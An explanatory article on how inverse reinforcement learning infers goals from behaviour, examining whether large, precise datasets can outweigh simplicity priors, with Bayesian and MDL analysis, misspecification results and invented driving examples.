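# Simplicity priors and identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning

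## Inferring goals from behaviour, and the question of data against simplicity

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer writes down a numerical goal and a learning program searches for behaviour that scores well on it. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the inverse problem, which is older than its name, to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of an optimal controller could recover the cost function it minimises, and to economists who in the 1970s tried to infer people's utility functions from their choices.

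AI safety researchers took up inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because human values are hard to write down, while records of human behaviour are plentiful. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans name the computer scientist Stuart Russell as the most notable proponent of using IRL to learn human values. They think the approach is promising but full of pitfalls. One difficulty is that many goals fit the same behaviour, so IRL methods usually need a way to choose among them, and a common one is to prefer simple goals. Would a large and precise enough record of behaviour override that preference, in favour of an account of the goal that is physically accurate but not what anyone wanted?

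### A recorded driver

Suppose a computer logs a person's drive home. At each moment, the *state* consists of the car's position, direction and speed, and the colour of the traffic light. The *action* is what the driver does with the steering wheel, brake and accelerator. The *transitions* are the probabilities T(s′|s,a) of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, which for a car amount to its dynamics. The log is a list of state-action pairs, (s₀,a₀), (s₁,a₁) and so on.

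A *reward function* R gives each situation, or each action in a situation, a number for how much the driver values it. Progress towards home might earn a small positive number, a hard jolt a negative one, a collision an enormous negative one. Drivers also care about what comes later, so the theory adds up future rewards with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + …

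With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of the same reward now.

The driver's *policy* specifies what they do, or how likely they are to do each thing, in every situation, including those that never came up on this trip. The *planner* is the decision rule that turns the reward function into that policy. A perfectly rational planner always picks the action with the highest expected total discounted reward. A tired or impatient driver has a different planner and may behave differently with the same reward function. The log contains only the actions that the policy produced on this trip, not the reward function or the planner.

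Copying the driver's policy may be enough on roads much like the recorded ones, but a machine that has the reward can work out how to drive where the driver never went. Andrew Ng and Russell, who wrote one of the first machine-learning papers on IRL in 2000, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes this phrase in its account of self-driving cars. Cao and colleagues make the same point from economics. To predict what agents will do in a changed environment, an observer needs the specific reward they face, and a reward function that merely reproduces the observed choices may not be enough.

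### Priors, likelihoods and short descriptions

Bayesian IRL treats the unknown reward as something to have probabilities about. According to *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramachandran and Amir gave the earliest formulation in 2007. The observer starts with a prior P(R), the probability of each reward function before seeing the log D, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

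P(R|D) = P(D|R) · P(R) / P(D)

The term P(D|R) is the likelihood, the probability of the logged actions if R were the true reward. Nothing in Bayes' rule supplies it. It has to come from a *behavioural model*, the planner that the method assumes the driver to have. The usual choice is noisy rationality (also called Boltzmann rationality), which *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) writes as

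P(a|s,R) = exp(αQ(s,a,R)) / Σ exp(αQ(s,a′,R)),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. Q(s,a,R) is the discounted reward the driver can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, and α sets how reliably the driver picks the better option. At α = 0 the choices are random; as α grows they approach perfect rationality. Other behavioural models fit into the same scheme, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, and each gives a different likelihood. The same log can therefore support different conclusions about the driver, depending on what the analyst assumed.

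Suppose the driver comes to an amber light and can brake or carry on. Braking is worth 2 units more than carrying on under a "safety" reward, and 1 unit less under a "hurry" reward. With α = 1, a noisily rational driver brakes with probability 0.88 under the safety reward and 0.27 under the hurry reward. Each time the driver brakes, the odds in favour of the safety reward go up by a factor of about 3.3, so braking at ten lights in a row multiplies them by roughly 140,000.

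Data can distinguish between reward functions only when they predict different behaviour, and often they don't. Cao and colleagues repeat an old observation of Russell's that if the observer assumes a perfectly rational driver, a constant reward function makes every action optimal and is therefore consistent with any log. Assuming noisy rationality instead addresses this case, because a driver with a constant reward would choose at random and the log would show it. But the observer can still construct a reward function that gives a high reward to whatever the driver did in each recorded state and zero to everything else. This function fits the log very well but doesn't predict what the driver would do in unrecorded states, such as those in the next town.

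So a method needs a way to choose among rewards that fit equally well, and description length is the most general criterion available. The description length of a hypothesis is the number of bits needed to write it down in a fixed language. Its ideal form is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the hypothesis. A reward such as "make progress, avoid collisions, don't jolt the passengers" takes a few lines of code, while a table with a separate entry for each of a million states will usually take millions of bits. A *simplicity prior* assigns lower probability to hypotheses with longer descriptions, typically halving the probability for each extra bit. The *complexity penalty* is the number of bits by which the prior disfavours the longer of two hypotheses.

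Working methods often use cruder priors. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists a uniform prior for when the analyst knows only the range of the reward, and Gaussian or Laplacian priors for when the analyst expects rewards close to particular values. According to the paper, most non-Bayesian IRL algorithms amount to searching for the most probable reward under some prior, so a method may have a prior even if it never mentions one.

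In the amber-light case, suppose the safety reward takes 17 more bits to write than the hurry reward. The simplicity prior then makes it about 131,000 times less probable at the start. Each observation in the driver's log supports the safety reward by 1.7 bits on average, which is its *accuracy gain*, so ten stops roughly offset the 17-bit penalty. The penalty stays fixed while the gain accumulates for as long as the safety reward keeps predicting better.

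### The 2018 exchange

In *ISO: Name of Problem*, a short post of 24 July 2018 on LessWrong, a discussion forum with much writing on AI alignment, John Wentworth raised the worry that data might outweigh simplicity in an unwelcome way. Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, thought the problem must already have a name and asked readers for it.

Wentworth imagined someone who points an AI system at a group of people and asks it to figure out what they want and then do it. The system might conclude that they want friendship, challenge and status. It might also conclude that they want to maximise the number of copies of certain molecules in their cells, maximise the entropy of the universe, or minimise physical action. (In physics, action is a number assigned to the whole path a system takes through time, and the laws of motion can be read as a rule that nature follows the path of least action.)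 These answers have some basis, since natural selection does, at least locally, favour genes that copy themselves, and the atoms in a person do obey the laws of motion. Wentworth asked what data could show the system that the person meant the humans and not their atoms.

One reply, which another participant attributes to the user Qiaochu, held that IRL never has to face this question, and gave driving as an example. The input is video from inside a car, or a list of times and positions. All the interesting variation in such data comes from the driver's choices, so a reward that reproduces the data should capture the driver's preferences at the intuitive level. The programmer has already set the level of description by choosing the format of the data, the reward function and the actions.

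Other participants were not satisfied with the reply. One said that it applies only to "narrow" value learning, which at best yields a system that pursues subgoals similar to a person's. It fails, the participant said, for what the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls ambitious value learning, the attempt to learn people's long-term preferences. Another asked whether, given unrealistic computing power, a reward about the action of "this configuration of atoms" wouldn't fit the data very well but give useless advice outside the training set. If only the programmer's choices prevent this, the programmer has in effect picked a prior.

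In the defence that followed, the commenter made the prior explicit by pointing out that IRL algorithms tend to have complexity penalties, which select a simplest reward from the many that could reproduce the data. Modelling a car journey atom by atom would be an absurdly inefficient way to reproduce driving data. The commenter expected that even with large amounts of computing power, a substantially more complicated reward would not be worth the added complexity.

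Wentworth answered that, given enough sufficiently precise data, the physically correct model's accuracy "is going to swamp the complexity penalty". He granted that a model at the level of atoms would need a ridiculously huge amount of data, but one at an intermediate level, such as a reward written in terms of genes, might need much less and still not be what anyone wanted. He also thought it a bad idea for a powerful system's safety to depend on its having seen too little data. When a commenter doubted that accuracy must outweigh the complexity penalty, Wentworth cited the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which describes how Bayesian conclusions converge as data accumulate, and agreed that it holds only under certain conditions.

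Both arguments are incomplete. The defence assumes that an atom-level account is far longer than a human-level one, but the principle of least action fits on one line, and most of the length comes from specifying which atoms are where. Wentworth's argument needs data in which atomic detail makes a difference. If the log records only steering and braking, an atom-level model can improve only on whatever the simpler model fails to predict about those actions. The format of the data, which Qiaochu's reply relied on, therefore limits the accuracy gain without necessarily removing it. Moreover, the goal in the model that best predicts a person may not be the person's actual goal. Wentworth later worked on a related difficulty, called the pointers problem.

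He conceded that his argument would fail if a programmer excluded atom-level simulation from the space of models the algorithm considers. But he said this would raise other issues, which he did not specify, especially for a system that has to be safe in general and not just at driving.

### Too little data, too many rewards, the wrong model

More data of the same kind reliably corrects a mistaken inference only if the mistake arose because the log of behaviour was too short. An inference can also be mistaken because of *partial identifiability*, where several reward functions fit even perfect knowledge of the policy, or *misspecification*, where the true process is not among the hypotheses, for instance because the behavioural model is wrong.

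Collecting more data is a straightforward remedy for a short log. Cao and colleagues give the obvious estimator of a policy, which is the number of times the driver took an action in a given state divided by the number of visits to that state. After three amber lights the estimate may be badly off, but after three thousand it will probably be within a couple of percentage points. In the limit it is exact, provided that the driver keeps returning to every state. This condition matters in practice because, if the driver never meets ice, even a very long log gives no evidence of how they would drive on it.

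Even very large datasets can be short in this sense, because, as Steinhardt and Evans point out, internet services hold brief snapshots of many people and seldom anyone's long, complete history. If a student spends evenings reading course notes, the reading will probably leave a trace online, but the exam and the internship that explain it may not. Rohin Shah, who introduced their post on the Alignment Forum, writes that this particular worry would disappear if one had the person's entire policy.

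Knowing the entire policy does not remove partial identifiability. Cao and colleagues separate estimating the policy from inferring a reward from a known policy. Once an observer knows a driver's policy exactly, further observations of that driver in the same environment add no information about the reward. Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, since adding 5 to every reward changes no choices, but some of it can matter when the environment changes. A driver who slows down near a school may dislike speed there for its own sake, or may care only about a child who could run out later. The two rewards could produce identical driving on this road but might produce different driving on a road with a fence along the pavement. Cao and colleagues regard disentangling immediate from future rewards as the fundamental challenge of IRL.

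When two rewards predict the same behaviour, no amount of data can favour one over the other. The choice between them depends entirely on the prior, so the observer will prefer the right reward only if the prior favoured it. If the planner is also unknown, even more combinations of reward and planner fit the data, including degenerate ones in which the planner ignores its reward and produces the observed policy anyway.

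If the observer's model of behaviour is misspecified, more data can make its inferences worse. Steinhardt and Evans simulate an observer of Alice, who has nine days to write a paper, cares about it, and puts it off until the last day. Working carries a penalty of 1 unit, and the observer tries to infer the reward she attaches to finishing. One version of the observer assumes that she is rational apart from random noise. A rational Alice would do the work on the first day or never, so this observer treats each idle day as evidence of indifference, and after six days it is very confident that she does not care about the paper. Another version allows that she may be a hyperbolic discounter, someone who gives disproportionate weight to immediate penalties, and it never becomes confident that she is indifferent. When Alice finally finishes, the first observer attributes the whole sequence to a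 high level of noise and returns to roughly its initial beliefs.

Choosing a better psychological model, as Alice's case seems to require, may still not identify the right goal, and this difficulty bears directly on Wentworth's argument. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal could reach 100%, but a minor error about how the task leads to the goal could reduce its accuracy below 99%, and the data would then favour the wrong goal. They accept that a more detailed record of how the person does the task might restore the correct model's advantage. They are wary of relying on this, because language models that treated text as a chain of words had long predicted text better than models built on grammatical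 trees, although linguistic theory favoured the trees.

Excluding atom-level models, the way out that Wentworth mentioned, deliberately misspecifies the model. This probably does little harm for a self-driving car, which can learn that people stop at red lights without knowing the true physics of the driver. But if a learner had much more detailed data about people and no true model of them among its hypotheses, it would settle on whichever remaining model fit the data best. The example of the boring task shows that a close fit can have little to do with what the person wants.

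## Statistical theory: when data outweigh a complexity penalty

How much data would a longer account of a driver's goal need in order to overtake a shorter one? The simplicity prior and Bayes' rule together give a number. Let K be the complexity penalty against the longer hypothesis, in bits. Each observation x multiplies the odds for the longer hypothesis by p_long(x)/p_short(x), the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses gave to it. Logarithms in base 2 turn the multiplication into addition, so after n observations

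log₂(posterior odds for the longer hypothesis) = Σ log₂[p_long(xᵢ)/p_short(xᵢ)] − K ≈ nd − K,

where d is the accuracy gain, the average of the terms in the sum. The longer hypothesis takes the lead after about K/d observations. If d is zero it never does.

As long as d stays positive, even a huge K only delays the point at which the longer hypothesis becomes more probable than the shorter one. The change is abrupt. With a gain of 0.1 bits per observation, the longer hypothesis is about a thousand times more probable a hundred observations after the crossover.

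### An invented example

Suppose we have three models of one driver's log, with invented figures for their lengths and losses. A goal-level model ("get home, don't crash, don't jolt the passengers", plus a behavioural model) takes 2,000 bits to write and loses 1.00 bit per observation, which means it gives a typical observation a probability of one half. A middle-level model, perhaps of reflexes and habits, takes 20,000 bits and loses 0.90 bits per observation. An atom-level model takes a billion bits and loses 0.80. Each model's total is its length plus n times its loss, where n is the number of observations, and the model with the lowest total is the most probable.

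| Observations | Goal-level total (bits) | Middle-level total (bits) | Atom-level total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12,000 | 29,000 | 1,000,008,000 |
| 180,000 | 182,000 | 182,000 | 1,000,144,000 |
| 10 million | 10,002,000 | 9,020,000 | 1,008,000,000 |
| 10 billion | 10,000,002,000 | 9,000,020,000 | 9,000,000,000 |
| 100 billion | 100,000,002,000 | 90,000,020,000 | 81,000,000,000 |

The middle-level model's complexity penalty is 18,000 bits larger than the goal-level model's, but it fits each observation a tenth of a bit better, so it scores better overall after 180,000 observations. The atom-level model overtakes the middle-level one at just under ten billion. Chance can shift these crossovers slightly. If the log-ratio for a single observation varies by about half a bit, the first crossover could come some 2,000 observations earlier or later.

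At one observation a second, 180,000 observations take 50 hours of driving and ten billion take about 317 years. On these numbers, the middle model is the one to worry about, which fits what Wentworth wrote about levels of description between people and atoms in the 2018 exchange. Pooling the logs of many drivers would provide the data sooner, but it would also raise the atom-level penalty, because every driver has different atoms. A description of human reflexes might fit all the drivers with small adjustments.

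Taking readings more frequently during the same drive helps less than adding independent readings would. A car's current position nearly determines its position a tenth of a second later, so both models predict most of the extra readings equally well. For such a log, d must be the average gain per reading, given all earlier readings.

### What a description costs

The totals in the table are *two-part codes*, the original form of the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen developed in papers from 1978 onwards. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, writes the quantity to minimise as

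L(H) + L(D|H),

the bits needed to describe the hypothesis plus the bits needed to describe the data with its help. For a hypothesis that gives probabilities, L(D|H) is −log₂ P(D|H). The hypothesis with the smallest sum is therefore also the most probable one under a prior proportional to 2 to the power −L(H), so the principle and the simplicity prior agree.

The defence of IRL in the 2018 exchange relied on the complexity penalty, and MDL theory supports that defence only while data are scarce. Grünwald describes the preference for short hypotheses as a strategy for small samples, not a claim that the world is simple. In one of his examples, an analyst fits polynomials to noisy points from an exponential curve. No polynomial equals the exponential, but higher degrees can approximate it more closely on a finite interval, and MDL selects higher degrees as points accumulate.

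A different description language would change K, but the invariance theorem of Kolmogorov complexity limits how much. The shortest programs for the same data in two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. If a new language lengthened the middle-level model by 10,000 bits relative to the goal-level one, the crossover in the invented example would still happen, but at 280,000 observations instead of 180,000. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) extends this kind of guarantee to codes built on transformers, the neural networks behind most language models. It proves that there is a universal two-part code, one that describes any dataset in at most a constant number of bits more than any rival two-part code needs. In a code of this kind, the prior over the network's weights sets the description length, so the choice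 of prior determines K, while the accuracy gain depends on the data and the two hypotheses.

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, and Grünwald notes that practical MDL therefore uses restricted languages, which are too weak to express every program. Some regularities in the data cannot be stated in these languages. A programmer who wants to keep atoms out of the hypotheses could choose a restricted language for that reason.

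For models with adjustable parameters, the penalty grows with the number of observations, n. Each fitted number must be specified to some precision, and n observations justify a precision of roughly 1/√n, which takes ½ log₂ n bits. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, give the general result. Up to a constant, the log-probability that a model with t parameters assigns to the data is its best achievable fit minus (t/2) log n. Statisticians use the same expression as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Because the penalty grows only with log n, an accuracy gain that grows in proportion to n eventually exceeds it. For a model with 1,000 extra parameters and an accuracy gain of 0.1 bits per observation, this happens at about 82,000 observations. At ten times that number, the gain is 82,000 bits and the penalty is still under 10,000.

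### Finer measurements

Wentworth asked for data that were precise as well as plentiful, and precision enters the formula through d. If the physical model is true, d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the simple model from it,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂[p(x)/q(x)],

which is the average number of bits by which the true distribution p predicts its own data better than q does. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced the measure in 1951, and Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures* lists "information for discrimination" among its names.

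Rounding the data cannot increase this divergence. The divergence on the fine data equals the divergence on the rounded data plus the average divergence on the discarded detail once the rounded value is known, and neither term is ever negative. *Kullback and Leibler* (2014), a blogger's notes on the 1951 paper, describes that paper's closing example, in which an observer samples from four categories and has to pick the best summary among those that lose information.

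Another invented example, this time with brakes, shows how the choice of summary can affect the result. A sensor records the pedal as untouched, light, firm or hard. The simple model gives each reading a probability of 25%. The true physical model gives 40% to "untouched", 10% to "light", 40% to "firm" and 10% to "hard". Here d is 0.28 bits, so the data outweigh a penalty of 18,000 bits after about 65,000 observations. If the logger merges "untouched" with "light" and "firm" with "hard", both models predict 50% for each merged reading, d falls to zero, and the data never outweigh the penalty. If it instead merges "untouched" with "firm" and "light" with "hard", the true model predicts 80/20, the simple model predicts 50/50, and d remains 0.28 bits. The format of a log can therefore have the effect that Qiaochu's reply to Wentworth relied on, but only if it discards exactly the detail on which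 the models differ.

The rule about rounding assumes that the physical model is true. If both models are wrong, d is the difference between their divergences from the truth, and rounding can increase or decrease it. For example, a rough physical simulation that predicts large movements well but small ones badly would do better on a log that omits the small ones.

More precise data also contain more noise. Grünwald gives the example of a sequence of 10,000 fair coin tosses, which almost certainly has no description much shorter than the sequence itself. No hypothesis can get its average loss below the entropy of the true process, which measures the part of the data that is unpredictable in principle. If that entropy were 0.85 bits per observation in the invented example, a loss of 0.80 would be impossible, and no model could improve on the goal-level one by more than 0.15 bits per observation.

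### Starting conditions

A physical model's total must also include its starting conditions, which here are the positions and speeds of the driver's atoms. Grünwald illustrates this with a table of falling objects, in which each row gives an object's drop height and the time it took to land. A compact code states the coefficients of the quadratic that expresses Newton's law, then the heights, and then the small deviations of the measured times from the predicted ones. The code states the law only once but has to include a new height for every drop.

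In the driver's case the log doesn't contain the starting conditions, so the atom-level hypothesis has to carry them itself. The cost may also grow with the length of the log. In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting state grows exponentially, and each further second of equally accurate prediction requires roughly the same number of extra bits of starting precision. Drivers also breathe, warm up and take in light, and the microscopic details of all this arrive from outside as new starting conditions. If they cost r bits per observation, the log-odds become

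n(d − r) − K.

The atom-level model has a gain of 0.10 over the middle-level one. If r is 0.04, the crossover moves from ten billion observations to nearly seventeen billion. If r is 0.10 or more, there is no crossover. The size of r for a human body is a question of physics, and the statistical theory does not determine it.

A modeller could keep the model's description from growing by leaving out the microscopic state. The physical model would then average its predictions over all the states its atoms might be in, weighted by probability. This averaged model has a fixed length, but it gives up the sharper predictions that the exact state would allow, and its loss might be closer to 0.90 than to 0.80. If its weights are right, no other model can beat it in the long run. It may still do no better than a far shorter description of the driver's habits, in which case d is zero and the penalty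 of a billion bits is permanent. Even if the physical theory is true, Wentworth's argument as applied to atoms therefore depends on whether the microscopic detail that an observer could feasibly describe improves predictions of what people do.

### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem and the die

Wentworth supported his claim by citing the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which goes back to Laplace and is named after results by Sergei Bernstein in 1917 and Richard von Mises in 1931. It assumes that the data come from a model with a fixed number of adjustable parameters θ, whose true value is θ₀. As the number of observations n grows, the posterior distribution of θ approaches a normal distribution with variance 1/(n·I), centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that fits the data best. I is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the average fit worsens as θ moves away from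 θ₀. "Approaches" means that the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any set of values tends to zero.

Two observers want to estimate how often a driver brakes at amber lights. One starts with no opinion, and the other believes the figure is near 25%, as strongly as if they had already watched 40 lights. After the driver brakes at 70 of 100 lights, the observers estimate 70% and 57%, respectively. After the driver brakes at 7,000 of 10,000, both estimate 70%, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. The prior no longer matters, which is the part of the theorem that Wentworth needed.

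The result has conditions, which Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, and Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, set out:

- The true distribution belongs to the model.
- The likelihood varies smoothly with θ.
- Different values of θ predict different data, and the Fisher information is finite and not degenerate.
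- The true value does not lie on the edge of the allowed range.
- The prior density is continuous and positive around the true value.

Some of these conditions are easier to relax than others. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, drops the usual smoothness assumptions when the log-likelihood is concave in θ and the prior is log-concave. For infinite-dimensional settings, *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) cites work in which the result's validity depends on subtle geometrical and topological details of the model and the data source. In IRL, two of the conditions fail in ordinary practice. Rewards that predict identical behaviour violate the requirement that different values of θ predict different data. A programmer who excludes the true process gives it a prior probability of zero, which no amount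 of data can raise.

Wentworth himself gave an example of failure. An observer models rolls of a possibly weighted die as draws of numbered balls from a box, without replacement. A run of sixes should suggest that the die is weighted towards six, but the box model makes another six less likely because fewer sixes are left. If the box starts with ten balls of each number, five sixes lower the model's probability of another six from 17% to 9%. A simple model of a possibly weighted die, which initially treats all faces as equally likely, raises it to 55%. After ten sixes, the box model gives an eleventh a probability of zero. If the eleventh comes up, the model's loss is infinite and Bayes' rule gives no defined posterior. Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem for wrong models, in its version for independent observations, rules out a related failure by requiring a finite divergence between the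 truth and the best available model.

Wentworth concluded that the theorem typically fails when an observer is restricted to a badly inaccurate model, and he didn't think this was a significant problem for his argument. That seems right as long as a true physical model is among the hypotheses. But the theorem is also less relevant to his argument than the citation suggests, because it describes how certainty about θ grows within one model of fixed size. His argument compares models of very different lengths, and the much simpler calculation of nd − K supports it.

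### When every model is wrong

A list of hypotheses about a person is unlikely to include the exact true process. When it doesn't, the posterior generally moves towards the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, meaning those that predict best. An atom-level or gene-level model can therefore be favoured without being true, if its predictive advantage over its rivals outweighs its extra complexity penalty.

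Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, found that the posterior eventually concentrates on a set of parameter values that may contain more than one point, and that it need not converge within that set. Suppose a driver has a 50% chance of braking at each amber light, and the observer considers only a cautious reward, which predicts a 75% chance, and a hasty one, which predicts 25%. The two are equally wrong. Each stop multiplies the odds for the cautious reward by 3, and each failure to stop divides them by 3. After 10,000 lights, a typical difference of 100 between the counts of the two outcomes puts the odds at about 5 × 10⁴⁷ to one for the favored reward. With enough further observations, the other reward will eventually be favored just as strongly. The posterior will therefore almost always put nearly all its probability on one wrong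 reward, but which one will change over time.

Berk's later paper, *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970), gives conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point even though the model is wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart's *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) shows that the posterior also concentrates near the least-divergent points when the hypotheses have infinitely many dimensions. Recorded behaviour is harder to analyse because what a driver does now depends on what happened a moment ago. Shalizi's *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) establishes sufficient conditions for convergence when every hypothesis is wrong and the data have complicated dependencies, so convergence does not require independent observations.

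An observer can converge to the least wrong hypothesis and still have the wrong level of confidence. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) prove that the posterior under a wrong model still approaches a normal distribution in large samples, but that its width may be wrong. In their example, the model assumes a variance of 1 and the data have a variance of σ². The width of the credible interval, the range that contains the answer with a given probability under the posterior, doesn't depend on σ. If σ is 3, the interval is a third as wide as it should be, and a nominal 95% interval contains the right value only about 49% of the time. More data narrow the interval without correcting this ratio. If a system used a posterior this narrow over a person's reward to decide when to hold back, it would hold back too rarely.

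The interval in that example is at least centred on the mean, which is presumably what the analyst wanted to know. When the analyst is inferring a goal, nothing guarantees that the estimate will centre on the right one. Bochkina distinguishes the least-divergent parameter from the parameter of interest, and notes that most work assumes they are equal, often because the analyst has constructed the problem that way. In IRL the parameter of interest is what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans's simulation of Alice, a procrastinator, shows how far the least-divergent reward can be from what the person wants when the behavioural model is wrong.

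Bochkina reviews simulations in which the set of hypotheses is not convex, meaning that an average of two hypotheses may not itself be a hypothesis. In these simulations, the posterior approximates the best average of hypotheses instead of concentrating on the best single one. The predictions of behaviour from a set of reward functions will usually form a non-convex set too. A person who is cautious on some days and hasty on others behaves like an average of two rewards' predictions, which may not match the prediction of any one reward in the set.

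### Making large samples count for less

The same mathematics applies in ordinary statistics. Miller and Dunson observe that even when a simple model is almost right, a standard Bayesian analysis will reject it once the dataset is large enough, and will keep adding complexity to fit discrepancies of no practical importance. They fitted mixtures of bell curves to data from two slightly lopsided groups. It takes many small symmetrical curves to imitate a lopsided one, so as the dataset grew to as many as 10,000 points, the analysis reported more and more groups, and the two real ones could no longer be identified.

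Their remedy, the *coarsened posterior*, drops the assumption that the model produced the recorded data exactly. It conditions instead on the weaker event that data from the model would lie within some distance of the recorded data. Nobody knows the right distance, so the method gives it a prior, an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. When the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the result is approximately the usual posterior with the likelihood raised to the power

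1/(1 + n/α).

The effective sample size is 1/(1/n + 1/α), which is close to n when n is much smaller than α and never exceeds α.

For example, suppose faulty recording makes a fair coin appear to land heads 51% of the time, and one hypothesis says the coin is fair while the other allows any bias. The standard posterior favours the first hypothesis initially, then switches to the second at around 24,000 tosses, according to the BIC-type calculation. To tolerate errors of about two percentage points, Miller and Dunson set α to 1,250. By their formula, the probability that the coin is fair then levels off at about 96%, however many tosses follow. If the coin lands heads 56% of the time, which is outside the tolerance, that probability falls below 1%.

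They also tried the method on real data from 2,379 births, with 71 possible predictors of a baby's weight. The standard analysis included about ten predictors. With α at 100, the coarsened analysis typically kept only the baby's length. With α at 500, it added the mother's weight at delivery and, with weaker support, the length of the pregnancy. They doubt some of the extra predictors in the standard analysis, which may be compensating for a slight error in the model's form.

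One of their simulations is more relevant to inferring goals. The outcome depended on a single variable through a slightly curved line, but the model allowed only straight lines and included four irrelevant variables, all strongly correlated with the relevant one. As the sample grew, the standard posterior gave weight to irrelevant variables that helped reproduce the curve. At 10,000 observations, its 95% intervals for three of the six coefficients were far from the true values, including one of the two coefficients that mattered. An IRL method with a slightly wrong behavioural model could similarly add features to the reward until it reproduced the driver's errors, and with enough data it would assign those features high probability.

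In the invented driving example, coarsening replaces n with an effective number of observations that can't exceed α. The middle-level model needs 180,000 effective observations to overtake the goal-level model, so with α at 100,000 it never does. With α at a million, it does so after about 220,000 real observations. The atom-level model needs ten billion effective observations, so it still never takes the lead. A method of this sort could answer Wentworth's objection that a system's safety should not depend on its having seen too little data, because the cap would hold however much data the system saw.

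But someone has to choose α, and setting it too low also causes problems. Suppose the example includes a fourth model, which treats the driver as nearly random, takes 100 bits and loses 2.00 bits per observation. The goal-level model needs 1,900 observations to overtake it. If α is below 1,900, the system never learns that the driver has a goal, and if α is above 180,000, the system may pass beyond the goal to the reflexes. An analyst cannot tell from the log that α should lie between these two figures. Miller and Dunson derive α from the amount of corruption the analyst expects, and say they would like a way to infer it from the data. Their interpretation of α also fits this use poorly. To count the goal-level model's shortfall of 0.1 bits as corruption, an analyst would have to set α at about 14, which would give a driver's whole history no more weight than 14 observations.

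Coarsening also weakens all evidence equally. A driver's single swerve into a ditch to avoid a child may reveal more about the driver's goals than a year of commuting, but in a long log the method would reduce the weight of both.

### What the winning model contains

All these results rank hypotheses by how well they predict, with a penalty for length. None of them requires the top-ranked hypothesis to include a goal. An atom-level simulation could assign probabilities to the driver's actions using only the laws of motion, a starting state and a rule for reading off the position of the steering wheel, with no reward function. One could redescribe the atoms as agents that want to minimise physical action, as in Wentworth's original worry, but this version would make the same predictions as the equations of motion. The d between the two versions is therefore zero, and no data can show that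 the atoms have goals.

Standard IRL hides the issue because it considers only hypotheses that pair a reward function with an assumed behavioural model, so the winning hypothesis always contains a reward. Any regularity in the driver's behaviour that the behavioural model leaves out can improve the predictions only by entering the reward. On Grünwald's account, Rissanen would have no statistical objection to such a hypothesis, because he regarded models as languages for describing useful properties of data and denied that they had to correspond to a true state of nature. But that correspondence matters a great deal for a system that will act on the reward. Suppose that the middle-level model becomes the preferred hypothesis at 180,000 observations because it includes the half-second that the driver needs to react to a red light. Its extra 18,000 bits describe a delay in the driver's nerves.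 Including the delay improves the prediction of when the car will stop, but the driver would rather not have it.

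## Conceptual arguments: which level of description a goal belongs to

Would a physical model of a driver, accurate down to the last atom, contain the driver's goal, or anybody's? A participant in the 2018 exchange raised this question using the example of a squirrel. Data that record a person's behaviour may also record a nearby squirrel, and an AI system meant to serve the person has to pick out the right optimising process from everything in the data. The participant thought it did not matter whether several of these processes consist of the same atoms.

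### True descriptions that look like goals

The principle of least action, one of Wentworth's examples, has the form of a goal. For a thrown ball of mass m, the action is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, added up over the flight:

S = ∫ (½mv² − mgh) dt.

The principle fixes the start and end of the flight, and the ball follows the path between them with the smallest action S. (More exactly, small changes to the path leave S unchanged to first order, and in some systems the path isn't a minimum.) If a one-kilogram ball leaves a hand and returns to it a second later, its path peaks at about 1.2 metres and has an action of about −4 joule-seconds. If the ball had stayed in the hand for that second, or gone twice as high, the action would have been zero.

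A goal is mostly a ranking of end points. The principle of least action provides no such ranking, although one can describe a ball as "wanting" to minimise action. A driver's atoms obey the principle whether the driver goes home or to the pub. An assistant that took the principle as the driver's goal would therefore have no basis for choosing what to do, since all its options satisfy the principle equally. An assistant that instead tried to lower the action by choosing end points as well as paths might do something bizarre, but the laws of motion are no evidence that the driver's atoms have that goal.

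Gene copying is a more troublesome example because it predicts some of what people do. Hunger, sexual desire and love of one's children all make sense as products of natural selection. A reward written in terms of gene copies would therefore predict behaviour considerably better than a model of random choice. But that reward describes the process that produced the person, and the person may not have gene copying as a goal.

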